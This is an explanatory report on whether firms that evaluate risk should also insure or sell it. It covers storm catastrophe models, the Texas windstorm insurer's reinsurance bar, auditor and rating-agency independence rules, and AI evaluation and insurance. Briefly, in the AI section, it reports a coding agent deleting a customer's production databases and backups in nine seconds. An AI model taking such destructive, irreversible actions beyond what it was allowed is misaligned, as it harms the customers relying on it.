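# Should those who evaluate a risk be barred from bearing, insuring or selling it?

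## Who evaluates risk, who bears it and who sells it?

Risk evaluation means estimating how likely a harm is and how much it would cost. Insurers use these estimates to set prices, regulators use them to judge whether an insurer holds enough money, and companies use them to decide whether a product is fit to sell. Some firms only evaluate risk, while others also insure the harm, sell the product that may cause it, or earn a commission on the insurance. Whether one firm should combine evaluation with these other roles is a familiar dispute in property insurance, and it now also concerns firms that test advanced AI systems.

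An evaluator is a person or firm that estimates or tests a risk for others to rely on. A risk bearer, such as an insurer or a manufacturer who must pay damages, loses money if the harm happens. A seller earns money by selling the risky product, insurance on it or a remedy for it. Brokers who arrange the insurance also count as sellers. An evaluator has a stake when ownership, a contract or income makes its earnings depend on what it finds or on what follows from the finding. A separation rule bars an evaluator from also bearing or selling the same risk.

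### A storm risk, from homeowner to reinsurer

The owner of a house on a hurricane coast bears all of its storm risk until she buys a policy, perhaps through an insurance broker. The insurer then bears most of the risk in return for a yearly premium. The owner still bears the deductible, which is the first part of any loss, and anything above the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay.

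Damage to one house does not threaten an insurer, but a hurricane that damages 20,000 of the houses it covers may. Insurers therefore buy reinsurance, which covers part of their own losses. Under an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays the part of the insurer's loss above an agreed amount, up to an agreed ceiling. A reinsurance broker usually negotiates the contract and spreads it over several reinsurers, which may pass some of the risk on again.

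The amount of reinsurance the insurer needs depends on a loss it has probably never suffered, so it uses a catastrophe model, software that simulates many possible disasters to estimate an insurer's losses and their probabilities. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted a primer, included in *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025), that divides these models into four modules. Suppose the house is worth $400,000 and the deductible is $8,000. The hazard module contains a catalogue of simulated storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability, and computes the wind each storm would bring to the address. The vulnerability module converts wind into damage. For a house of this age and construction, a certain gust might destroy 15% of the value, or $60,000. The exposure module stores the facts about the house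 and its policy. The financial module subtracts the deductible and records a $52,000 loss to the insurer. The software repeats the calculation for every house and every storm, and adds up the results.

In *Broker Overview*, a presentation from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, Darr, Kaminski and Waller (2026) showed the output for a sample insurer. The insurer loses $9 million in an average year. Each year it has a 2% chance of a single event that costs at least $85 million and a 1% chance of one that costs at least $200 million. An insurer can use such a list to find its probable maximum loss, which is the loss it expects to exceed only with a stated probability, such as one year in 50. The NAIC primer applies the term to a single event, while other users add up all the events of a year. The choice hardly matters in the sample, where the one-in-50 loss is $85 million for a single event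 and $87 million for the whole year.

Insurers have good reason to want this software. Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, they relied on past claims. Modellers then projected insured losses of as much as $13 billion, but insurers who worked from historical data did not believe them. The losses came to $15.5 billion, according to the NAIC, and helped to bankrupt several insurers.

However, the models leave a lot of room for judgement. The NAIC warned that results can differ widely even when two modellers start from the same list of houses, and insurers often adjust the output, choose the settings that suit their business or blend several models. The small print on Darr and colleagues' slides describes loss modelling as "an inherently subjective and imprecise process". Who pays the modeller matters much more because there is more than one defensible answer.

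The roles also overlap. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a large modelling firm that now belongs to Moody's, states in the same small print that it does not engage in insurance or reinsurance. But the broker Guy Carpenter licenses software from RMS and its rival Verisk, runs it for clients and presents the results, so it helps evaluate risk as well as selling cover.

### An AI risk, from developer to liability insurer

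In the AI version, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) sells access to a model, and a customer lets that model act on the customer's own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old.

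The customer bears such a loss first. It may claim on its cyber insurance, but cyber policies are usually written for intrusions, and an agent that uses valid credentials is not an intruder. Some cyber insurers now cover AI failures expressly, though only $500,000 of a firm's $5 million in cyber cover might apply to AI. General liability insurers are moving the other way. Verisk, which sells storm models, also drafts standard policy wording, and its new optional clauses let insurers exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes.

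If a court holds the developer liable, the developer's liability insurer covers the loss up to the policy limit. Current limits are low. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer, warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. For the largest harms, the developer therefore bears most of the risk until its money runs out, and the victims bear the remaining losses.

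The developers' demand for outside insurance is less clear. Flo and Rudolf, two entrepreneurs who spent a month exploring an AI insurance start-up before abandoning it, concluded that frontier developers mostly do not need outside cover and understand their own risk far better than any insurer. In the Journal report, the chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the biggest companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. His evidence is more recent, but he has a commercial interest in demand for AI insurance.

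The outside evaluator is separate from this chain. It might test how often an agent deletes files without permission, or whether a model will help an attacker break into a network. The developer uses the results, and insurers increasingly do too. Underwriters, the people at an insurer who accept and price risks, now ask AI companies for evaluation results and model cards (a developer's published account of a model and its tests), according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Insurers also often base AI policies on simulation tests that they or a partner run, which the Journal report describes as a de facto audit.

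An AI evaluator usually knows less about how large the eventual loss will be than a storm modeller does. Flo and Rudolf studied AI tools for lawyers and found that the size of a loss depended almost entirely on the case: what the legal work was for, what harm the mistake did and how the judge viewed it. Testing a model can give some evidence of how often it errs, but the insurer must estimate the cost of each error from other sources, and it has few past AI claims to consult.

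### Kinds of stake

An evaluator in either chain can acquire a stake in several ways. In the table, "too low" means the evaluator has a reason to understate the risk, and "too high" means it has a reason to overstate it.

| Stake | Push on the finding | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the assessed party | Usually too low | The client can give the next contract to a milder evaluator. The push reverses if the client wants a high figure. |
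| Shares in the assessed party | Too low | Bad news cuts the value of the shares. |
| Insuring it | Too high before the sale of the policy; often too low afterwards, if outsiders will see the finding | A severe finding supports a higher premium. Later, the same finding can help people who claim against the policyholder. |
| Reinsuring it | Too high | A larger probable maximum loss leads an insurer to buy more reinsurance and to accept a higher price. |
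| Brokerage on its cover | Too high | Commission grows with the premium, and the premium grows with the amount of cover. |
| Sale of a remedy | Too high before the sale, too low after it | A severe finding creates a customer. After the sale, it suggests that the remedy failed. |

An auditor who charges an AI developer $300,000 a year earns nothing extra from a harsh report and may lose the account because of it. A reinsurance broker, by contrast, can earn more when the estimated risk is higher. According to Guy Carpenter's *Global Disclosure Policy*, the broker generally earns 10% of the premium on excess-of-loss contracts for a whole portfolio. Suppose the sample insurer buys $115 million of cover, for the part of a storm loss between its one-in-50 figure of $85 million and its one-in-100 figure of $200 million. If each dollar of cover costs five cents, the premium is $5.75 million and the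 broker earns $575,000. Now suppose a second, equally respectable model puts the one-in-100 loss at $250 million. The same degree of protection then takes $165 million of cover, and at the same price the broker earns $825,000. The broker would earn $250,000 more if the insurer relied on the second model, without having to falsify anything.

This incentive is limited because a high estimate of risk can make reinsurers raise their prices until the client buys less or moves to a rival broker. The sums show the direction of the incentive, but not how often brokers give in to it.

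A fee can bias a risk estimate upward or downward, depending on what the payer wants. An insurer may want a high estimate for one purpose and a low one for another in the same month. A high estimate of storm losses helps when it asks a regulator to approve higher premiums, while a low one helps when it shops for reinsurance or a rating agency checks its finances.

A reinsurer that runs an insurer's catastrophe model has a more obvious interest in the result, because a higher loss estimate can increase demand for the reinsurance it sells. A Texas rule addresses this conflict by barring the state's windstorm insurer from buying reinsurance from firms that run its catastrophe model.

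Insuring the risk is the hardest stake to classify. Trout (2026) argued in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers want accurate prices and, once they have issued a policy, profit from anything that makes the harm less likely. If an insurer underestimates the risk, it pays out more than it collected, and if it overestimates the risk, it loses customers. This gives the insurer a strong reason to be careful with an estimate it keeps for its own use, but a weaker one when a regulator or the public relies on the estimate, since the insurer may then gain from what they believe. Trout noted that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's legal exposure, but the policyholder learns less about what went wrong.

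### Conflict of interest, bias and disclosure

An evaluator has a conflict of interest whenever they have a stake in the answer, however honest they are. Findings are biased when they repeatedly miss the truth in the same direction. Either can occur without the other. A modeller with a large stake may still produce sound estimates out of professional pride or fear of exposure. Before Hurricane Andrew, insurers underestimated storm losses because their method was flawed, even though the mistake cost them dearly.

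When a harm is rare, an outsider can see a modeller's conflict of interest long before they can tell whether the modeller's estimates are biased. Suppose a modeller reports a 1% yearly chance of a $200 million loss when the true chance is 2%. The chance of ten years without such a loss is about 82% if the yearly risk is 2%, and about 90% if it is 1%. An insurer therefore learns almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the modeller halved the risk. Fifty quiet years would be better evidence, since the probabilities are then 36% and 61%, but nobody can wait that long to choose a modeller. AI developers usually replace an AI model well before any such record exists. Common AI failures are easier to check, because a second evaluator can cheaply repeat a test on a live system.

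Rule-makers who cannot observe bias directly can still address the conflict of interest, either by removing the evaluator's stake or by having it disclosed, in the hope that people who learn of it will discount the finding or go elsewhere. Guy Carpenter, a broker whose commission rises with the premium, keeps its stake but discloses it fairly fully. It publishes its usual commission rates, tells clients when it earns more than those rates, and lists the insurers and reinsurers in which its parent company holds shares. It also states that the reinsurers with which it places business are often its clients as well.

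Brokers disagree about what counts as a conflict they should disclose. Aon's *Reinsurance Solutions Brokerage Disclosure* gives the same 10% rate for excess-of-loss cover, and Aon says there that it does not consider serving competing insurers and reinsurers a conflict of interest, given its confidentiality policies. The larger London brokers also sell data analysis and consultancy to insurers, according to the *Wholesale Insurance Broker Market Study* by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A rule that applied only when a firm declared a conflict would depend on that firm's definition of the term, unlike a rule about ownership and income.

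Disclosure works best when readers can tell which way to adjust for the interest disclosed. Trout's article opens by disclosing that he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, and that he finished the research before he joined, so readers can weigh his case for insurance accordingly. The homeowner on the coast has a harder time because Guy Carpenter makes its disclosures to its client, the insurer. She never sees them, though her premium partly reflects the reinsurance. Even if she saw them, she could not work out how many dollars to take off the premium.

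Proposals for AI tend to combine bans with disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a plan for outside audits of leading AI companies, would bar auditors from any direct financial stake in the companies they assess. For other ties, it recommends public registers of conflicts, limits on the other services an auditor may sell, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer. It would not exclude every expert with a tie to the industry, because that might leave too few qualified auditors. It also notes that AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

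## Why can the Texas windstorm insurer not buy reinsurance from firms that run its catastrophe model?

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) sells wind and hail cover to property owners on the Gulf coast who cannot get it from private insurers. The Texas Legislature created it in 1971, after Hurricane Celia drove insurers away from the coast. According to Insurance Journal (2021), TWIA is not a state agency and receives no state money. It pays claims from premiums and, when those run short, from assessments, which private insurers that sell property cover in Texas must pay.

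Since September 2021, state law has barred TWIA from buying reinsurance from any insurer or broker that helps run the catastrophe models it relies on. The likely reason is that the law also bases the amount of cover TWIA must hold on those models' estimates, so a higher estimate would directly increase the sales of a firm that both helped run the models and sold TWIA reinsurance. But the legislature never put that reason in writing, and the bill that introduced the bar originally had quite different aims.

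### From the estimate to the purchase

Most insurers have some freedom to decide how much reinsurance to buy, but Section 2210.453 of the Texas *Insurance Code* requires TWIA to have enough funding to cover its probable maximum loss for a whole year, at a probability of one in 50. TWIA first counts the money that other parts of the statute provide, such as its reserve fund and borrowing. It then fills the gap with reinsurance and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a severe enough storm strikes.

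Bolivar (2026) reported in *TWIA caps 2026 catastrophe protection* that TWIA's board settled on a probable maximum loss of $4.3051 billion for the 2026 season. TWIA had $2 billion from statutory sources and expected another $25 million in its reserve fund. Reinsurance and bonds therefore had to supply the remaining $2.2801 billion.

If the modelling had produced a figure 5% higher, the probable maximum loss would have been $4.5204 billion, and TWIA would have needed about $215 million more cover. Its other funding does not grow with the estimate, so the amount of reinsurance and bonds would have risen by 9.4%. If each dollar of cover cost eight cents, TWIA would have paid about $17.2 million more in premium, and a broker on a 10% commission would have earned about $1.7 million more.

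The 8% price and the 10% commission are assumptions. Guy Carpenter and Aon publish 10% as their usual rate for excess-of-loss contracts, but TWIA's broker may have agreed to a different rate. The price is less certain. Artemis' *TWIA Board approve new catastrophe model weights, 2026 PML expected $4bn* (2025) reports that TWIA spent $416.6 million on $4.227 billion of cover in 2025, or 9.9%. Extra cover should cost less than this average because it sits at the top of the programme, which losses are least likely to reach. The meeting papers that contain Aon's *Catastrophe and Actuarial Services Proposal* (2021) also include slides in which the broker Willis Re claimed that a $255 million cut in the probable maximum loss had saved TWIA $12 million a year, or 4.7%, in a year when reinsurance was cheaper.

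TWIA entered 2026 with $1.95 billion of catastrophe bonds in force. If it could adjust them all to fit the new programme, it had to buy only about $330 million of new cover. The extra $215 million from a higher estimate would all have to be bought as new cover, raising new purchases by about 65%, to $545 million.

A 5% difference is small by the standards of storm modelling. *2026 Funding* (Murphy 2025), a memo from TWIA's chief actuary, includes Aon slides comparing the results of four models. Changing one setting, from storm rates based on the long historical record to rates adjusted for warmer seas or the next few years, raised the one-in-50 loss by an average of 6.9%. The choice of model mattered far more. For the properties TWIA insured in August 2025, the lowest estimate of the one-in-50 loss was $3.28 billion and the highest was $4.67 billion. TWIA adds 15% for the cost of handling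 claims, so the gap amounts to $1.59 billion of cover, worth $12.7 million to a broker at the assumed rates.

### What subsection (f) covers

Subsection (f) of section 2210.453 bars TWIA from buying reinsurance from any insurer or broker "involved in the execution" of a catastrophe model that TWIA uses to set its rates or to determine its probable maximum loss for the period the reinsurance covers.

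The duty falls on TWIA as the buyer. A broker breaks no law by running TWIA's models and then offering to place its reinsurance, but TWIA is not allowed to accept. The broker can do both jobs for every other insurer in Texas. Subsection (f) has no penalty of its own, although the state's insurance commissioner can issue orders to carry out the chapter. In practice, much depends on TWIA checking its own suppliers. Murphy did so in his memo, reporting that TWIA's broker, Gallagher Re, had not taken part in running any of the models the board would use.

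The bar also covers brokers, who commonly run models for insurers. Barring only reinsurers would not have prevented the most common overlap between modeling a risk and selling reinsurance for it. Unlike a reinsurer, a broker pays nothing if a storm hits.

The rate-setting part affects coastal homeowners even in years when TWIA buys no new reinsurance. TWIA's premiums have to reflect expected storm losses and the cost of reinsurance, and both depend on modelling, so homeowners have an interest in who does it. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that TWIA's own analysis that year found its residential rates inadequate by 44% and its commercial rates by 49%. Willis Towers Watson, then the parent of Willis Re, used a different method of projecting the probable maximum loss and found shortfalls of 32% and 42%.

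"Involved in the execution" is the loosest phrase in the subsection, and the chapter does little to clarify it. Someone who loads the property data, chooses the settings and runs the software is plainly executing the model, but a firm that wrote the software and licensed it may not be. The bill as first filed referred to an insurer that had "prepared" the model, and legislators replaced that word before the bill passed. On a narrow reading, a broker could own a model, license it to an independent firm that runs it for TWIA, and still place TWIA's reinsurance. In a notice to its agents, TWIA (2021) described the bar more broadly, as covering firms "involved in the modeling we use", which would probably include the model's owner.

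It is also unclear whether preparing the data counts as running the model. Willis Re's slides describe a project to improve TWIA's property records before the 2021 season. The project found that more than 10,000 condominium properties had been entered in the models as single-family homes, and that 50,595 locations with hurricane-rated roofs had been entered with the roof type unknown. Willis Re credited the corrections with cutting the one-in-100 loss by 6%, without any change to the software. This reduction ran against a broker's interest in a larger purchase, but Willis Re was using it to win TWIA's account, and such competition limits how much a broker can gain from high estimates.

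Three other gaps follow from the wording:

- Subsection (f) does not mention parent companies or subsidiaries. A group that keeps its modellers and its brokers in separate companies could argue that the broker was not involved.
- The subsection has no waiting period. A broker that ran the models for one season could place the cover for a later one, so long as TWIA no longer relied on its work.
- The bar applies to buying "reinsurance", while subsection (a) lists reinsurance and "alternative risk financing mechanisms" separately. If a catastrophe bond belongs in the second category, the firm that runs the models could arrange the bond.

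The law's treatment of bonds could matter most, because bonds already in force could meet about 86% of TWIA's requirement in 2026. That treatment may depend on how each deal is structured, since a bond's coverage can reach an insurer through a reinsurance contract.

### House Bill 769

Representative Mayes Middleton, who wrote House Bill 769, and Senator Larry Taylor, who sponsored it, both represented coastal areas. Coastal policyholders have a reason to want a low estimate, because their premiums pay for the required cover. TWIA can assess private insurers elsewhere in the state for losses that exceed its funding, which gives those insurers a reason to want enough reinsurance in place.

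The bill as filed would have required private insurers to reinsure TWIA for free. They could have passed on the risk by buying their own reinsurance, but not from an insurer that had prepared TWIA's model. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, the House Insurance Committee dropped the free reinsurance, applied the ban to TWIA instead of the private insurers, and extended it to brokers.

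The committee also added modelling instructions that would have required TWIA to hire "disinterested third parties" to run its models and publish the results. TWIA could have used only the model with the lowest probable maximum loss, instead of combining several, and would have had to leave out the cost of handling claims.

These instructions would have removed one source of bias but written another into law. On Aon's figures for August 2025, the method TWIA adopted for 2026 produces a one-in-50 loss of about $4.32 billion, while the House method would have produced $3.28 billion. TWIA would have had to hold over $1 billion less. Aon's slides also report that actual insured losses from US hurricanes between 2017 and 2022 averaged 1.4 times what a blend of three models had estimated. Aon is a large reinsurance broker and gains when insurers believe that models underestimate losses, and part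 of the difference comes from costs that the models leave out. Even so, the finding counts against always choosing the lowest model.

The House passed the package, and the Senate removed most of it. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021) of 19 May still lists the lowest-model rule. Two days later, the Center described a substitute with only two provisions. One restricted board votes on rates when a seat was vacant. The other was the reinsurance bar, which now covered any catastrophe model that TWIA relied on and also applied to rate-setting. The final text, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the administration of the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association* (2021), records votes of 22 to 9 in the Senate and 127 to 14 in the House. It also required the Texas Department of Insurance to write the changes into TWIA's plan of operation, which governs how TWIA works, within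 60 days of the law taking effect.

The analyses give almost no reasons for the ban. They all repeat the same general purpose, that "interested parties" wanted more reforms so that TWIA could serve efficiently and effectively as insurer of last resort. None explains why a modeller should not sell reinsurance or alleges that anyone had inflated an estimate. The conflict-of-interest rationale is therefore an inference from the wording, though the phrase "disinterested third parties" in the House version makes that inference fairly safe.

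The objections are nearly as thin. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2021) for the House hearing on 30 March shows the cities of Galveston and Corpus Christi and the Coastal Windstorm Insurance Coalition in favour of the bill. Three insurance industry groups, including the American Property and Casualty Insurance Association, testified against it. The list records positions on the whole bill, and insurers had a much stronger reason to object to its original demand for free reinsurance than to the bar. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2021) for the Senate hearing on 20 May shows nobody against the bill. Several of the same groups were listed as "on" the bill, without taking a side, as was the Reinsurance Association of America, the trade body for the companies whose sales the bar could restrict.

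Texas Action's *HB 769* (2021), a vote recommendation to legislators, opposed the bill on the grounds that the legislature would be "micromanaging windstorm insurance" when sound actuarial principles should guide rates. That is a reasonable objection to the rules on rate votes, and would have been a stronger one to the lowest-model rule. It has less force against the reinsurance bar, which leaves actuaries free to reach any estimate they like. The bar does restrict TWIA's choice of suppliers, and that drawback appeared within months.

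Later amendments have not changed the bar. House Bill 3689, passed in 2025, lowered the funding standard from one in 100 to one in 50 and allowed the insurance commissioner to adopt or approve TWIA's method for calculating it. The wording of subsection (f) is the same in the 2024 statute (Justia, *Section 2210.453. Funding Levels*, 2024) and the current one. Further changes to the section that take effect in September 2027 do not alter subsection (f) either.

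### Two contracts instead of one

Before the law, TWIA relied on Guy Carpenter. In September 2021, the month the bar took effect, it asked for separate bids for a reinsurance broker and for a firm to help with catastrophe modelling. TWIA (2021) announced on 2 November that a board committee had recommended Willis Re as broker and Aon for the modelling. Bury (2021), in *Twia set to hire Willis Re and Aon as Guy Carpenter exits*, reported that both choices followed a review of arrangements previously held by Guy Carpenter.

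Guy Carpenter had bid to stay on as broker, according to Artemis' *TWIA committee votes to change reinsurance broker to Willis Re*. Its securities arm had helped bring every TWIA catastrophe bond to market since 2014. The committee reviewed best and final offers in December, and TWIA announced that it had again chosen Willis Re, which Arthur J. Gallagher had by then bought and renamed Gallagher Re. Gallagher Re was still TWIA's broker and Aon its modeller when the board settled the 2026 programme.

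Two firms bid to be the broker, but only Aon bid for the modelling. A broker that takes the modelling contract gives up any commission on TWIA's reinsurance, which may have put other brokers off. Firms that only build models could have bid, but TWIA wanted results from several competing models, which large brokers already license and have staff to run. With one bidder, TWIA had no other price or method to compare with Aon's.

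It is hard to tell whether the split has saved TWIA money. Its one-in-100 loss rose about 55%, from about $4.03 billion for the 2021 season to $6.227 billion for 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of policies grew 51%, from 185,000 to 280,000, which could account for most of the rise. TWIA also changed its mix of models every year from 2021 to 2025, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of changing the firm that ran them.

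### When the modeller is also a broker

TWIA's modeller, Aon, is one of the world's largest reinsurance brokers. Aon also has a catastrophe model, Impact Forecasting, which competes with those of Verisk, Moody's RMS and Cotality. In its 2021 proposal, Aon offered to run the models and help TWIA "determine purchase level of reinsurance". It reported that it placed more than $45 billion of reinsurance premium a year and modelled more than 70% of the US homeowners' insurance market. For an ordinary client, Aon could supply the model, run it, advise on how much cover to buy and earn commission on the purchase.

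That scale is an argument for Texas's narrow rule, because banning every firm that sells reinsurance from modelling would remove much of the industry's expertise. Texas lets a broker do either job, but not both for TWIA. The rule also makes sense for TWIA because its legal minimum means that a higher estimate forces it to buy more reinsurance, whereas a private insurer that distrusts its broker's estimate can buy less.

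Aon still has an interest in how much weight its own model, Impact Forecasting, receives. TWIA's board sets the weights, which have varied widely from year to year. It used RMS alone for 2023. For 2025 it gave Impact Forecasting 50%, RMS 25%, Cotality's RQE 25% and Verisk nothing. Of the four, Impact Forecasting had the lowest one-in-100 loss estimate and Verisk had the highest. The board's weights produced a probable maximum loss of $6.227 billion, while equal weights would have produced about $6.86 billion.

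If anything, the pressure here was to lower the estimate, since a board that has to fund the cover from premiums has its own reason to prefer a low figure. It does not look like a reinsurance seller was pushing the estimate up. Subsection (f) does not address the buyer's interest, though the commissioner's new power to adopt or approve the method partly checks it.

The 2026 method leaves less room for choice. Each year, the models with the highest and lowest results each get a weight of 20%, and the two in the middle each get 30%. Aon's figures for August 2025, in millions of dollars, illustrate the calculation.

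| Model | One-in-50 loss | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | 4,666 | 20% | 933 |
| Moody's RMS | 3,875 | 30% | 1,162 |
| Impact Forecasting (Aon) | 3,347 | 30% | 1,004 |
| RQE (Cotality) | 3,284 | 20% | 657 |
| Blend | | | 3,756 |
| Blend plus 15% for handling claims | | | 4,320 |

With newer data on the insured properties, the same method gave the final figure of $4.3051 billion.

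Blending makes it less profitable to distort a single model. If Impact Forecasting's result rose by 5%, the blended figure would rise by about $58 million, or 1.3%. At the assumed rates, a broker placing the cover would earn about $460,000 more, compared with $1.7 million if the whole estimate rose by 5%. But Aon runs all four models. An error in the property data, or a setting used in all four, would shift every result in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the shift. A bar on whoever runs the models can address this kind of influence.

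Publication also helps. A department rule requires TWIA to make public the models and versions it used, its settings, each model's result, the weights and any later adjustments. Outsiders can therefore redo the calculation above, though not the modelling behind it. Florida goes further and has a public commission review the hurricane models themselves.

Subsection (f) does not stop the broker from advising on how much reinsurance to buy. In February 2026, Gallagher Re and Aon both gave the board presentations on tail value at risk, which is the average loss in the years that reach a given threshold. On one version of Verisk's model, the one-in-50 loss was about $4.5 billion before the cost of handling claims, but the average loss in years at least that bad was $9.4 billion. That average is useful to an insurer, and it is also a good argument for buying more reinsurance. Private insurers would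 have had to pay for anything above the legal minimum, and the law forbids them to recover the cost through policyholder surcharges. The board voted to buy only the minimum.

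## Which other laws separate evaluators from owners, insurers and sellers?

The Texas bar covers one buyer and one kind of purchase. In other industries, lawmakers and courts have separated evaluators from firms with a stake in their findings, usually after a scandal or a disaster. Most of these rules concern who owns the evaluator, or what else it sells to the company it assesses. Hardly any mention insurance, so their value as precedents depends on how similar an insurer's stake is to the stakes they address.

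### Company auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays the fee. By the 1990s the large audit firms were also selling consulting to the companies they audited. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tried to limit this before a scandal made the practice famous. FTI Consulting's *SEC Independence Releases* describes rules that took effect in February 2001, with a transition period until August 2002 for valuation and internal audit work. The rules also required most public companies to disclose information about their auditor's other services in the annual proxy statement they send to shareholders.

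Enron, a Texas energy company, disclosed that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Investors had known about these fees for months when Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which went further than requiring disclosure.

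Section 201 of the Act, now in *§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code, bars an accounting firm from selling certain other services to a public company while auditing it. The banned services are bookkeeping, financial information system design, valuations and fairness opinions, actuarial work, outsourced internal audit, management or human resources functions, investment services such as brokerage and investment banking, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Act created to supervise auditors, can add to the list.

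Valuation and actuarial work most resemble the risk estimates that insurers buy. An actuary might calculate that an insurer needs to set aside $300 million for claims its customers have already made. If the insurer's auditor had produced that figure, it would later have to check its own work and might be slow to find fault with it. A reinsurer has a different stake, because it profits directly when the estimate is high.

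The SEC's rule implementing the ban lets an auditor do valuation and actuarial work if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not have to audit the results. An audit firm could therefore argue that it may run a catastrophe model for an insurer it audits if the insurer uses the output only to decide how much reinsurance to buy and keeps it out of its accounts.

The ban applies only between an auditor and its own clients, much as Texas bars a broker from doing both jobs for TWIA but not for other insurers. An accounting firm may value assets for any company it does not audit. It may also sell an audit client services the ban does not cover, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance and the company tells investors. Small services do not need advance approval if the company did not recognise them as non-audit work when it hired the firm, they total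 no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year, and the committee approves them before the audit ends.

The section also requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to leave an audit after five years. It bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year.

Unlike the Texas bar, section 201 has a strong sanction. A companion provision, two sections after the U.S. Code's *§ 7231*, makes it unlawful for a firm that has sold a client a banned service to issue the client's audit report. The Board inspects audit firms and can discipline them under the U.S. Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* chapter. It can also exempt a firm or a transaction case by case, subject to SEC review, under the Code's *Auditor Independence* provisions. Section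 201 remains law, and the only later amendment the Code records is a spelling correction in 2010.

Section 201 does not mention shares or insurance. Separate SEC rules bar an auditor from owning shares in a client.

### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for it. The large agencies still rated Enron's debt as investment grade four days before its bankruptcy. Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in 2006, and *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) set out the SEC's first rules for registered agencies. The SEC tightened them after 2008, when many highly rated mortgage securities failed.

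Rule 17g-5, the SEC's main rule on credit rating agencies' conflicts of interest, bans only some of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17g–5* (2021), an agency may keep certain conflicts if it discloses them to the SEC and enforces written procedures to manage them. The conflicts it may keep include being paid by the borrower for the rating, being paid for other services, and having an affiliate that underwrites securities. One corporate group may therefore rate bonds and help sell them.

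The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17g–5* (2016) sets out eight conflicts that disclosure cannot cure. Four of them bear most directly on evaluators with a stake. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating if:

- the agency itself, an analyst who worked on the rating or the person who approved it directly owns securities of the rated party, unless that party is a national government;
- the agency or an affiliate advised the borrower, or the bank arranging the deal, on the borrower's legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities;
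- anyone who helps to set ratings or rating methods also takes part in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales considerations;
- the client that asked for the rating supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in its last financial year.

The others cover ratings of an agency's own affiliates, analysts who are directors of the rated company, analysts who negotiate fees, and gifts.

The SEC added the ban on advice in February 2009. Before the financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could adjust a package until it earned the rating they wanted. A rating agency that suggests the adjustments and then rates the result is assessing its own advice, like an auditor checking a valuation it prepared.

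The revenue limit would be hard to meet in a small market. An agency with ten clients that pay equal amounts earns exactly 10% of its revenue from each and could not rate any of them, so it needs at least eleven. Storm modellers can sell to hundreds of insurers, but an evaluator that tests only frontier AI models has a handful of possible clients.

In December 2009 the SEC tried to make rating agencies check each other. Chapman's *Overview of Rule 17g-5* traces the change to concern about "ratings shopping", in which the bank arranging a deal picks the agency that offers the best rating. An agency hired to rate such a deal must now list it on a restricted website, and the arranger must give rival agencies the same information it gives the hired one. The rivals can then publish their own ratings without being paid for them. An agency that uses this access for ten or more securities in a year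 must rate at least 10% of them. The arranger still pays the agency it hires, but rivals can more easily expose a lenient rating.

The SEC's 2014 amendments banned people at rating agencies from working on both ratings and sales. An agency may still sell other products as long as its analysts take no part in selling them, and the SEC can exempt agencies that are too small to divide the work. The SEC has enforced the ban against Morningstar Credit Ratings, which settled for $3.5 million in 2020. Inside Mortgage Finance reported the SEC's finding that the agency's analysts had engaged in sales and marketing in 2015 and 2016.

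Under the U.S. Code, only the SEC enforces the law against registered credit rating agencies. Rule 17g-5, which remains in force, requires the SEC to suspend or revoke an agency's registration if it finds that a violation affected a rating. That test is demanding because it is much harder to prove that a conflict changed a rating than to prove that the conflict occurred.

The ownership ban might not cover an agency that insured the debt it rated. The seller of a credit default swap promises to pay the buyer if a borrower defaults, much as an insurer would, but it owns no part of the borrower. The agency would probably have to disclose and manage this conflict, but the list of banned conflicts does not mention it.

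The European Union's rating agency regulation, number 1060/2009, goes further on ownership because it also covers the agency's shareholders. The EU adopted it after the financial crisis and added the shareholder rules in 2013. If an investor holds at least 10% of both the agency and a company, the agency may not issue a new rating of that company. If the agency has already rated the company, it must disclose the conflict immediately and consider whether to re-rate the company or withdraw the rating. If both stakes are at least 5% but either is below 10%, the agency may issue the rating but must disclose the overlap.

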